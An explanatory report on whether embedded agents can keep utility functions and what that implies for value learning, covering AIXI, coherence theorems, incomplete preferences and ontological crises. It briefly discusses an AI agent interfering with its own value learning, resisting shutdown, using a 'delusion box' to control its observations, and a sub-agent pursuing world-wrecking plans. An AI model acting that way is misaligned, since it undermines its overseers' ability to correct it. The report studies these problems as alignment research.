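# Does embedded agency require giving up utility functions, and what would that leave of value learning?

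## The standard agent model and the agent that is part of its world

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are physical parts of the world they act on. Most theories of rational choice start instead from the standard agent model, in which the agent stands outside its environment, receives information through fixed inputs, acts through fixed outputs, and picks whichever action scores best. The model usually includes a utility function, which is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. No person, robot or computer program fits this model, because each is a physical part of the world it is trying to change. Whether a theory that accounts for this can keep the utility function is partly a question for philosophers of rationality. It is also a practical question in AI safety, because some plans for making AI systems act on human wishes end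 by giving the system a utility function to maximise.

### Scoring outcomes, and learning someone else's scores

Suppose a woman can get to work by bus or by bicycle, and wants to arrive on time and dry. Her utility function might give 10 to arriving on time and dry, 4 to arriving late and dry, and 3 to arriving on time and wet. The bus is late on three mornings in ten. The bicycle is never late, but it rains on four mornings in ten. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The bus has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 and the bicycle has 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the bus.

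That calculation used three separate things: numbers for what she wants, probabilities for what she believes, and a way of predicting what would happen if she took each option. Embeddedness could undermine any one of them without affecting the others, which is a large part of why the question is harder than it looks.

Now suppose her phone plans the journey for her. She could type in the three numbers for her commute, but doing the same for everything a person cares about is probably hopeless. In value learning, the AI system instead infers what people want. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes agents that learn their values interactively from their programmers, other people or their surroundings.

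The phone cannot work out what she values from one choice, because several explanations could fit it. Say it sees her cycle on a morning with a 40 per cent chance of rain. If the other numbers are right, a wet arrival might be worth more than 5.5 to her, rather than 3. Or it might be worth 3 after all, and she thought the chance of rain was below about 26 per cent. Or she might have cycled out of habit, without weighing anything. Armstrong's paper is about a further difficulty, which is that an agent that already has some values while it learns new ones has a motive to interfere with the learning. A phone that currently values short routes would have a reason to keep her from teaching it to value pretty ones.

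### AIXI, a full theory of the agent outside

The standard agent model has an unusually exact version in AIXI, a theoretical agent due to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use AIXI as their foil. At each step AIXI sends out an action, and the environment then sends back an observation and a reward, where the reward is simply a number. At step *k* AIXI chooses the action

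$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \ldots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, and *m* is the last step AIXI takes into account. Each *q* is a computer program that serves as one hypothesis about the environment. *U* stands for a universal computer that runs the programs, not for utility.

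The formula is easiest to read from the right. For any sequence of actions, AIXI collects all the programs that would output a given sequence of observations and rewards in response. That sequence starts at step 1, so AIXI excludes any program that doesn't reproduce the past. Each remaining program *q* has a weight of 2 to the power of −ℓ(*q*), where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. AIXI multiplies the total weight of the programs that predict each possible future by the total reward in that future, from now until step *m*. AIXI then evaluates the alternating sums and maxima from the last step back to the present. The sums average over what the environment might send, and the maxima reflect AIXI's assumption that it will choose the best action at every later step.

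For example, suppose AIXI has one step left and only two programs fit everything it has seen, one 20 bits long and the other 23. The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer. It predicts a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and 0 for the right. The longer program predicts 0 for the left button and 5 for the right. Left then scores 8 × 1 = 8 and right scores 1 × 5 = 5, so AIXI presses left. If the longer program predicted 10 for the right button, AIXI would press right. With more steps left, AIXI may also explore, since finding out which program is correct can lead to more reward later.

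AIXI's formula adds up the rewards it receives and assigns no value to the state of the world. If two environments would send back the same observations and rewards whatever AIXI did, AIXI has no basis for preferring either, even if people flourish in one and suffer in the other. Demski (2020) makes the same distinction in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, pointing out that a utility function over worlds can depend on things the agent never observes, while standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect reward, does not allow for that.

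So AIXI, the best-known formal model of an agent outside its world, does not have the kind of utility function that most value-learning plans call for. One can fairly say that it has a utility function if an "outcome" is a stream of inputs, because the sum of rewards gives every such stream a number. But the commuter wants to be dry, which is different from wanting a sensor reading that she is dry.

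### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant explain the contrast with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game amounts to a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which one he is playing, but for any given game he knows what every sequence of presses would do. Because the game cannot affect his brain, he never has to think about himself and can treat himself as a single, unchanging unit.

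AIXI is a mathematical version of Alexei. Given some assumptions, it does reasonably well in every computable environment, but no computer could run AIXI itself. The guarantee depends on the agent being computationally more powerful than anything in its world. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic".

Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Four things are true of her that are not true of Alexei.

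Emmy has no well-defined inputs and outputs. Alexei can imagine different button presses and compare their results, but Emmy's action is itself a fact about the environment. She will only ever take one action, so it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the alternatives. The boundary around her is also unclear. If a second robot runs the same program and has had the same experiences, her decision may determine what both of them do, and the theory has to specify whether she should choose as though she controlled both.

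Emmy is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store even one accurate and fully detailed model of it. Bayesian reasoning, the usual account of learning, starts with a large collection of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with the evidence. Since every hypothesis Emmy can hold is wrong somewhere, the mathematical guarantees that assume the collection includes the true world do not apply to her.

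Emmy can reason about herself and change herself. This lets her improve, but her goals are stored in something she can edit, whereas nothing in the game can change Alexei's. She needs some assurance that a change she thinks is an improvement will not alter her goals in ways she would now reject.

An embedded agent is also made of the same kinds of parts as everything else, and some of those parts may start to pursue aims of their own. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that wants to save the world sets up a sub-agent whose only job is to make money. The sub-agent then proposes plans that look merely profitable but would wreck the world for further profit.

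These features overlap. Emmy can improve herself because she has parts to rearrange, and a world much bigger than she is has room for copies of her, which make it unclear what counts as her output. Demski and Garrabrant warn against reading the features as a partition, but use them to divide the subject into four research problems: how an embedded agent chooses, how it models a world larger than itself, how it passes its goals to a more capable successor, and how it keeps its parts from working against it.

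Value learning is a case of an agent handing on its goals to a successor. The initial agent is a person and the successor is an AI system, which has to learn the goals of someone who is less intelligent than it is, is not fully consistent, and may not describe the world in the right terms. The situation is like that of the commuter and her phone, except that the phone is now much cleverer than she is.

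None of this shows that utility functions must be given up. *Embedded Agency* is presented as an informal survey of obstacles, and its claim that Emmy "doesn't have a function" refers to the map from actions to results that Alexei has. A utility function maps results to numbers, so an agent could lack Alexei's map and still have a clear ranking of results. The survey continues to discuss Emmy's goals and how she might keep them.

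The survey includes one obstacle that directly concerns the utility function, the ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world, and the crisis occurs when its goal refers to things that its improved model no longer contains. But Demski and Garrabrant list this as an open problem, and it would take a further argument to show that utility functions must be given up.

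### A worry about one research agenda

The question in its present form comes from a discussion of a research agenda that Stuart Armstrong, then working on AI safety in Oxford, published in June 2019. Armstrong proposed combining one person's many partial and conflicting preferences into a single utility function for an AI system to act on. According to the introduction to the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI does most of the inferring, while people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method for combining the preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic critique, summarises the finished function as a ranking of whole histories of the world.

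One reader who commented on the agenda liked it and accepted that some formal process of synthesis was necessary, but was less sure that it should produce a utility function. The reader gave the example of a designer who wants a robot to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off, and who already has a good test for this. The test takes a decision process and returns a score, whereas a utility function usually takes states of the world. So the designer has to add one step that extracts a decision process from a world state and another that converts the score into utility. The robot then has to predict which world states its own decision process will lead to, and maximise the resulting utility. A robot with superhuman predictive ability might trace all the dependencies in this chain, including ones the designer missed, but for a less capable robot each conversion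 adds another possible source of error.

The commenter then raised the worry behind this report's question, that embedded agency would require dropping utility functions "in a deep way", and that this would turn out to be connected to whether the agenda works, or which parts of it do. The commenter was still optimistic that Armstrong would find something useful, and allowed that the detour through histories of the world might be what keeps a goal stable as an agent becomes more intelligent.

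The worry contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. Embeddedness might rule out the utility function but leave most of the value learning agenda intact, if most of the work is finding out what people prefer and the utility function is only a format for the answer. Or the utility function might survive in principle while the agenda fails for reasons unrelated to embeddedness.

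Demski says his post of the following year also began as a thought about Armstrong's agenda, and Armstrong was among those who discussed it with him. The post argues against what Demski calls reductive utility, roughly the view that utility can be computed from a complete physical description of the world. He stays close to ordinary expected utility theory throughout, and proposes to give up less than the title suggests or the commenter feared.

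"Dropping utility functions" can evidently mean quite different things, so this report starts with the reasons for having a utility function and what would count as dropping it. It then covers the function's inputs. Another reader of the agenda asked Armstrong what the function would take in, and whether the states it ranks include the inside of the AI. Next come the demand that an agent be able to compute its utilities, and the rule for choosing, where Emmy's missing map from actions to results causes the problem. One research programme responds to that problem by keeping the utility function and replacing the probabilities. The report discusses that programme before considering whether an agent that can rewrite itself has reason to keep a utility function or to acquire one. It then applies these questions to each part of Armstrong's agenda, and afterwards to other plans for value learning.

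## What makes a utility function necessary, and what would count as dropping it

The usual reason for expecting a rational agent to have a utility function is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. The commuter's bus is a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of arriving on time and dry and a 30 per cent chance of arriving late and dry. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if her preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms, numbers for how much she likes each outcome can be derived from those preferences alone.

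### The four axioms

In the version that Thornley (2023) gives in *There are no coherence theorems*, the axioms apply to any lotteries X, Y and Z:

- Completeness: the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or likes Y at least as much as X.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
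- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

Continuity rules out infinite stakes. If the commuter would rather be on time than late, and late than dead, there must be some risk of death small enough that she would accept it rather than be late.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u* on outcomes such that

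$$X \succeq Y \iff \sum_o p_X(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o p_Y(o)\,u(o)$$

Here *p*ₓ(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o* in lottery X, and the left-hand side means the agent likes X at least as much as Y. The agent thus ranks lotteries by expected utility.

This gives the commuter's numbers a meaning. Her 4 for arriving late and dry means that she is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a 1/7 chance of her best outcome (10) and a 6/7 chance of her worst (3), since 1/7 × 10 + 6/7 × 3 = 4. If she doubled every number, or added 100 to each, the numbers would still describe the same preferences.

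The theorem applies to an agent's preferences, however the agent produces them. A phone could satisfy all four axioms by looking up its choices in an enormous table, with no utilities stored anywhere. So an AI system could have a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense even if none appears in its code. To show that it lacks one, we would have to find an axiom that its preferences break.

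### Paying for what you already have

The best-known argument for satisfying the axioms is that an agent that breaks them can be led to pay for nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with a professor negotiating a job in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers C to A for the money, B to C for the prestige at slightly less money, and A to B for the same reason. He has contract A, and the dean lets him swap it for C, then C for B, and then B for A, each time for a $20 bribe. He ends up with the contract he started with and has lost $60. No utility function fits these preferences, because *u*(A) would have to be greater than *u*(B), *u*(B) greater than *u*(C), and *u*(C) greater than *u*(A).

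A professor who knew all the offers in advance would do better. He would see that if he ever held B he would pay to get A back, so he would buy C and stop there, having paid once for a contract he prefers to his original one. But the dean could use a version by Gustafsson that works despite foresight. The dean first offers to let the professor keep A for $20 and make no more offers. If the professor refuses, the dean offers him B for free. If he refuses that too, the dean offers him C for free, and if he turns down everything he keeps A and pays nothing. The professor reasons backwards. At the last offer he would take C over A. At the second he would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So his first choice is between A minus $20 and B, and as long as he prefers A to B by more than $20, he pays for a contract he could have kept for nothing.

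This is a strong argument against cyclic preferences. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* presents avoiding circular payments as one instance of a large family of coherence theorems. Many writers on AI safety have drawn a much broader conclusion from arguments like these, usually that a sufficiently capable AI system would stop wasting resources and would therefore behave as though it maximised expected utility. If so, an embedded agent would need a utility function just as much as AIXI-like agents do, and embeddedness could at most make the function hard to specify.

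### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects that the conclusion rules out much less than it seems to. Any sequence of actions maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* constructs one by rating the history with exactly those actions above every other history. Even a robot that twitches for an hour perfectly maximises a function constructed this way. The professor who hands over $60 also maximises his utility function if it gives 1 to histories in which he hands over the money and 0 to the rest.

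Gustafsson has to answer a similar defence. The professor might say that "A minus $20" and "A minus $20 when I could have kept A for free" are different outcomes, and that he likes only the first. If he can divide outcomes as finely as he likes, no series of choices is inconsistent. Gustafsson blocks this by counting two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. That seems reasonable, but it means money-pump arguments depend on a prior judgement about which differences an agent is allowed to care about.

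Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker conclusion than the one Shah attacks. By goal-directed behaviour she means consistently acting to make certain favoured outcomes more likely. She argues that coherence arguments imply a pressure towards such behaviour, even if they don't prove that every coherent agent behaves this way. One can also define the utility function over something narrower than whole histories, such as the final state of the world. An agent that cares only about the final state has no reason to use up resources going in circles.

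Shah's objection matters less for a plan such as Armstrong's than for predictions about AI in general. We can predict a great deal about what an AI system will do if we know which utility function over histories it maximises, but nothing from the mere fact that it maximises one. The objection does remove a reason for choosing a utility function as the format. If every possible behaviour fits some utility function over histories, then the threat of sure loss cannot be why Armstrong's synthesis has to end in a utility function.

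### Preferences with gaps

Thornley objects to the theorems themselves. He reviews the results cited as coherence theorems and finds none showing that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk an avoidable loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses, and neither are the related theorems of Savage and Bolker-Jeffrey. Dutch book arguments are about losses, since a Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. (Logical induction, discussed later, relaxes even that constraint.) The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that unless a policy maximises expected utility under some assignment of probabilities, another policy does better in every possible state of the world, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

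One could reply that "coherence theorem" loosely means any result linking avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency, and that many such results exist. This is fair, but it isn't an argument for completeness, and without completeness there is no single utility function.

Thornley argues that completeness is not a trivial requirement, even though an agent offered two things has to do something, because there are two ways of having no preference. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollars is indifferent, and an extra dollar in either pot would decide the choice. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg probably wouldn't decide it. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences, because it leaves some pairs of options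 unranked without treating them as equally good.

There is a money pump for gaps too, which Thornley credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang. The agent has the egg and is offered the album in exchange. It has no preference between them, so it might accept. It is then offered the egg back, minus a dollar. It has no preference between that and the album either, so it might accept again and end up a dollar short. But it doesn't have to accept, and Thornley suggests that it follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, it would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. It wouldn't be giving up anything it preferred to the album. He argues that the policy always works if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them.

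Gustafsson thinks there is a compelling money-pump argument for completeness. He and Thornley disagree because of a principle Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, under which whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Thornley's agent violates this principle, because it may take the egg minus a dollar if that is its first offer, but not if it has just given up the egg. Gustafsson argues that agents who stick to earlier plans in this way run into other problems. He may be right about rationality, but the claim about AI was a prediction that capable systems will end up with complete preferences. Agents have an easy way to avoid losses while keeping the gaps in their preferences, which is enough to put that prediction in doubt.

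Petersen (2023) formalizes this reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. His agent can pick any plan that it now finds acceptable, unless another plan it now finds acceptable previously beat that one outright. He proves that an agent reasoning backwards with this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about the future.

Such an agent might still fill in the gaps in its preferences as it makes choices. Having chosen the album once, it may have to keep choosing in line with that, until it acts just like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water. For agents that meet options they had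 never thought of, he proves that the number of mutually unranked options limits how far the filling-in can go. A critic in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* answered that the rule moves all the trammelling to the first step, when the agent picks its plan. This seems to describe correctly what an observer would see, but an agent that could have picked many plans still differs from one whose preferences dictated a single plan.

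Gaps also cause trouble once chance is involved. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, by the philosopher Ryan Doody, argues that any plausible theory for agents with gaps must violate transitivity if it obeys the Never Worse Principle, under which an agent may not disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative. An agent that violates transitivity is open to the more serious kind of money pump. Thornley runs into a similar cycle of preferences and rejects the principle that produces it, under which agents should prefer a gamble that might turn out better and never turns out worse. So defending gaps means giving up some principles that look harmless, though perhaps completeness looked at least as harmless.

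### A committee that can sign contracts

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences has several utility functions. A committee choosing a pizza, for example, might have one member who wants pepperoni and another who wants mushrooms, each able to veto any change. The committee will trade plain cheese for either topping, but once it has one topping it won't swap it for the other. Its preferences contain no cycles, but no single utility function describes them. Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any acyclic preferences over finitely many options. He thought that financial markets work like this, and that people probably do too. He expected that an AI able to read a person's wants from a complete brain scan would find several optimisers negotiating with each other.

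In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, the economist Nau reached a related result more formally. Nau removed completeness from a standard set of axioms and found that a set of expected-utility functions could represent preferences that satisfied the rest.

In Thornley's example, someone judges careers on love and money, and is sure only that love deserves between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight. An accounting career scores 0 for love and 10 for money, while a musical career scores 10 and 0. With love at 40 per cent, accounting gets 6 and music gets 4. With love at 60 per cent, accounting gets 4 and music gets 6, so neither career ranks above the other. If a pay rise takes accounting's money score to 11, its totals become 6.6 and 4.4. The job is now better than it was, but still unranked against music, which scores higher when love gets 60 per cent.

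Four years after his first post, Wentworth concluded that he had been wrong. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argued that the members of such a committee would do better to sign a contract that fills in the gaps. In their example John and David share a pizza and get random offers to change the topping:

| Topping, from John's favourite down | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
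| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they may never be offered that trade directly. So John agrees to allow the first move if David allows the second. If the two moves happen equally often, each pair of moves turns a mushroom pizza into a pepperoni one and leaves both of them one point better off. If one kind of offer is more common, they can randomise the contract to compensate. Once they sign, the pair has a complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell infer that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to change itself to remove them. They present the argument as informal, and it assumes that the parties agree about which offers are likely.

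Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the committee loses out only because its members veto each trade without looking ahead. He proposed that the agent reject any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. Under this rule, an agent that sees the route from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni will take it without a contract. If the agent can't see the route, it won't know it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

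Wentworth's best answer was that real agents look ahead but don't know which offers will come, and that small decision trees are poor models of the world. Thornley responded by treating an uncertain future offer as a lottery and applying the same rule. But he accepted that a designer or a training process might give a short-sighted agent complete preferences. He also admitted that while an agent has a clear reason to resist having its preferences reversed, it seems to have no particular reason to resist having the gaps in them filled. That is awkward for Thornley because he hopes to use these gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

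It seems that agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid sure losses, and that no one has shown they must end up with a single utility function. It is less clear whether these gaps would last.

### Giving up independence

Garrabrant, who co-wrote the survey that introduced Emmy, accepts completeness and rejects independence. Garrabrant points out in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* that a geometrically rational agent sometimes strictly prefers a lottery to every one of its possible results, which an agent satisfying von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms never does.

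Suppose one side of the commuter wants exercise and gives cycling a utility of 0.9 and the bus 0.1, while another side wants comfort and gives them 0.1 and 0.9. A geometrically rational agent calculates the expected utility for each side and then takes the geometric mean of the results, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. Cycling scores √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, and so does the bus. If she tosses a coin to choose between them, each side's expected utility is 0.5, so the coin toss scores 0.5. She prefers tossing a coin to either journey because the geometric mean is low when one side gets very little.

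This breaks independence. She rates cycling and the bus equally, so replacing the bus with cycling in half of a lottery should make no difference. But a lottery that gives her the bus either way is worth 0.3, and replacing the bus with cycling in one half raises that to 0.5.

The obvious objection is that she won't be able to stop. Whenever the coin comes down in favour of the bus, the bus is worth 0.3 and a fresh toss is worth 0.5, so she would pay to toss again. She can avoid this by committing to the result of the first toss, and one participant in the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's post noted that Garrabrant defends his view in this way. But that lets an earlier plan govern a later choice, which violates Gustafsson's separability principle. The disputes over independence and over gaps therefore depend on much the same question of whether an earlier plan may govern a later choice.

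An older objection to independence is named after the economist Maurice Allais. Many people would take a certain $1 million over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them would also take a 10 per cent chance of $5 million over an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both options, so no utility function over amounts of money fits both choices. Gustafsson defends the axiom in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, where he calls conflicts like this the standard objection to it. Whether or not the objection succeeds, a value learning system that assumes independence will misread people who make these choices.

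### Fitting a function to language models

The arguments so far concern what an agent must be like, but researchers have also studied what existing AI systems are like. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single consistent utility function could account for the choices a large language model makes between described outcomes across many scenarios. They found that the fit improved as models became more capable. They also tested whether the fitted functions have the expected utility property, meaning that a model values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of the values it gives to the results. They concluded that AI systems are forming value systems of their own, and proposed research on how to control those values directly, since adjusting outward behaviour might not be enough.

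Shah's objection doesn't refute this result, because a model could easily have failed the test. The researchers chose the outcomes, and each outcome must keep the same value across many comparisons. A good fit is therefore evidence that the model's answers are consistent with one another.

It is weaker evidence that the models have complete preferences. A model forced to choose between two outcomes will pick one whether it prefers that outcome, is indifferent or has a gap in its preferences. If it picks each half the time, a fitted function will treat the two as equal. To tell a gap from indifference, researchers would have to improve one outcome slightly and see whether the model then reliably chose it, as in Thornley's example of the egg and the album. Checking a system from its ordinary behaviour would be harder still. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro,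 2025) shows that when researchers can't choose which options people face, testing whether choices fit an incomplete preference becomes computationally hard.

The bigger limitation for embedded agency is that a model answering questions about outcomes is in nearly the same position as Alexei with his video game. It receives text and returns an answer, and someone else has already divided the world into outcomes and described them in words. The model doesn't have to work out which outcomes its own actions would lead to, and its answer doesn't change the outcomes or the model. Emmy has none of these simplifications, which makes her problem harder. A model could give consistent answers and still have no consistent way of applying them to a world that contains it.

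### Five degrees of change

Many different changes could count as dropping the utility function. The classification below is this report's own and runs roughly from the smallest change to the largest.

1. The function gets a new domain. The agent still assigns numbers and averages them, but the numbers attach to something else, such as computations instead of states of the world. All four axioms can hold. Someone who says that an agent should care about the world and not about its inputs is asking for a change of this kind.

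2. The function stays and the averaging changes. Garrabrant's agent still has numbers for outcomes but combines them with a geometric mean. Other theories replace the single probability distribution with a set of them and judge each action by its worst case. Independence usually has to go.

3. The agent values events, and there is no function on complete worlds underneath. The commuter can value "I arrive dry" without first valuing every possible history of the universe in which she does. This is what Demski proposes, and it preserves a form of expected value, because the value of an event is still an average of the values of the more specific ways it could happen.

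4. The ranking has gaps. Completeness fails, and a set of functions or a committee takes the place of the single function. A value-learning system could still learn a great deal about someone with preferences like these, but it would need some way to act when the functions disagree, and picking one of them arbitrarily would add a preference that the person doesn't have.

5. There is no ranking. The agent's preferences might run in circles like the professor's, or it might act from habit or fixed rules without comparing outcomes at all. A value-learning system that assumed a ranking would then be looking for something that isn't there, and would have to learn the person's rules or habits instead.

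## Testing what the function is defined over

The commuter's utility function assigns numbers to outcomes such as "on time and dry". These outcomes are defined in her own model of the world, which includes buses, clocks and rain but not individual water molecules. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so its model leaves out almost everything, and the agent revises the model as it learns. After a large enough revision, the model may no longer contain anything the utility function applies to.

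### A goal whose terms disappear

An agent in this position faces an ontological crisis. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It works out the temperature from the movement of atoms. Its programmers then give it a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent still has a rule for scoring movements of atoms, but its model no longer contains any, so it can't plan until it has some way of scoring the new states.

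An agent that values only its own inputs, as AIXI does, never has this problem, because the set of possible input sequences stays the same however much its theory changes. De Blanc rejects this solution for much the same reason that the commuter wouldn't accept a sensor reading of "dry" in place of being dry.

The world can also change while the description stays fixed. According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), "helpfulness" in a world full of AI-generated misinformation is a different concept from "helpfulness" in a world without it. If only the statistics had shifted, retraining on new data could fix the problem. But a set of values that someone wrote down earlier can't separate two cases if nobody could yet distinguish them. The paper argues that any capable system will routinely face this, because its own deployment changes the world it acts in. This is an argument and not an experimental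 result, but it does describe Emmy's position better than Alexei's. (Armstrong later worked on a closely related problem, model splintering, which comes up again with his agenda.)

### Matching two models by their behaviour

De Blanc proposes translating the old utility function into the terms of the new model. The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces a sensor reading. Both the change of state and the sensor reading may involve chance.

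Call the old model *O*₀ and the new one *O*₁. The method first looks for a map φ from the states of *O*₁ to the states of *O*₀. The map can be uncertain, so it might send a new state to one old state with probability 0.6 and to another with probability 0.4. The method also looks for a second map going the other way, written φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. It then picks the pair of maps that makes each model best at imitating the other, which means making this total as small as possible:

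$$\sum_x \left[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) \right] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

*T*ˣ is a model's table of what action *x* does to each state, and *A* is its table of the sensor readings in each state. *D* compares two tables and measures how badly the second approximates the first, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence summed over the columns. It is zero if the tables match. The first term, for example, compares two ways of predicting what action *x* will do. One uses the new model directly. The other translates the current state into the old model, predicts the result there and translates it back.

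Once the agent has the maps, the utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states that φ sends it to.

Suppose a robot looks after a lamp, which it models as either on or off. Its sensor reads "light" when the lamp is on and "dark" when it is off, and the robot has one button for each state. It assigns a utility of 1 to on and 0 to off. The robot then learns that the lamp is sometimes flickering when it arrives, and that a flickering lamp makes the sensor read "light" three times in four. Each button still turns the lamp fully on or fully off.

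On and off in the new model map to on and off in the old one. Flickering must map to on with probability 0.75 and to off with probability 0.25, because only that mixture makes the old model predict "light" three times in four. With these maps every term in the total is zero, so no other maps can do better. The utility of flickering is therefore 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, so the robot prefers a flickering lamp to one that is off, but would rather have the lamp on.

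That answer is definite, but it might be wrong for the owner. The 0.75 comes entirely from how the lamp behaves. If she wants the lamp on so that she can read, she may well prefer darkness to flickering, and the robot couldn't learn that from either model.

The paper's test used an agent in a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then discovers that there are five. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. A simple search, which started from random mappings between the old and new positions and made small improvements, got stuck on several different answers. The best of ten runs matched each end to the same end and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle positions. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other position got 0, as most people would expect. If the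 agent had instead valued the four old positions at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new middle position would have had a utility of about 1.5.

One critic worried about a line of ten positions that turns out to have a hundred. If the map sends each block of ten new positions to one old position, the utilities form a staircase, and the agent has no reason to move within a block. An uncertain map can smooth out the steps, as it did in the corridor. The critic also pointed out that a robot that is cautious about gambling with one resource may discover a second resource that its old model didn't contain. Its programmers would have to say whether it should be cautious about that one too.

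In some cases the method gives no sensible answer. Suppose that in a robot's old model, its owner can be either content or miserable behind the same smile, and the two states respond to every action in the same way. The method uses only behaviour, not labels, so it can swap the two states without increasing the total. It therefore can't choose between a translation that preserves the robot's goal and one that reverses it. The method also fails if the old model gave zero probability to a sensor reading that the new model allows. The third term of the total is then infinite for every possible map, so the method can't rank the maps.

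De Blanc also acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, covers only finite models, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change. In practice, a programmer might list a family of possible models and translate the utility function into all of them before turning the agent on. But an embedded agent is likely to need a model that isn't on the list.

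### Learning the model before filling in the goal

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) leaves the utility function's inputs open until the agent has learned a model. Hibbard was addressing a different problem, the "delusion box", a device that lets an agent control its own observations. Ring and Orseau had argued that several kinds of agent whose utility depends on what they observe would choose to use one.

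His proposal has two steps. The agent first finds the model *q* that best explains its history *h* of actions and observations, giving simpler models a higher prior probability. It then calculates

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

where *z* is a possible history of the model's internal states. The designer can't write *u*_q in advance, because the model doesn't exist yet, so she writes a specification for the agent to match to something in the model once it has one. In one of his examples, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The specification might include Smith's address and photographs of him. If the model implies a 90 per cent chance that Smith is healthy, given everything the agent has seen and done, then the utility is 0.9.

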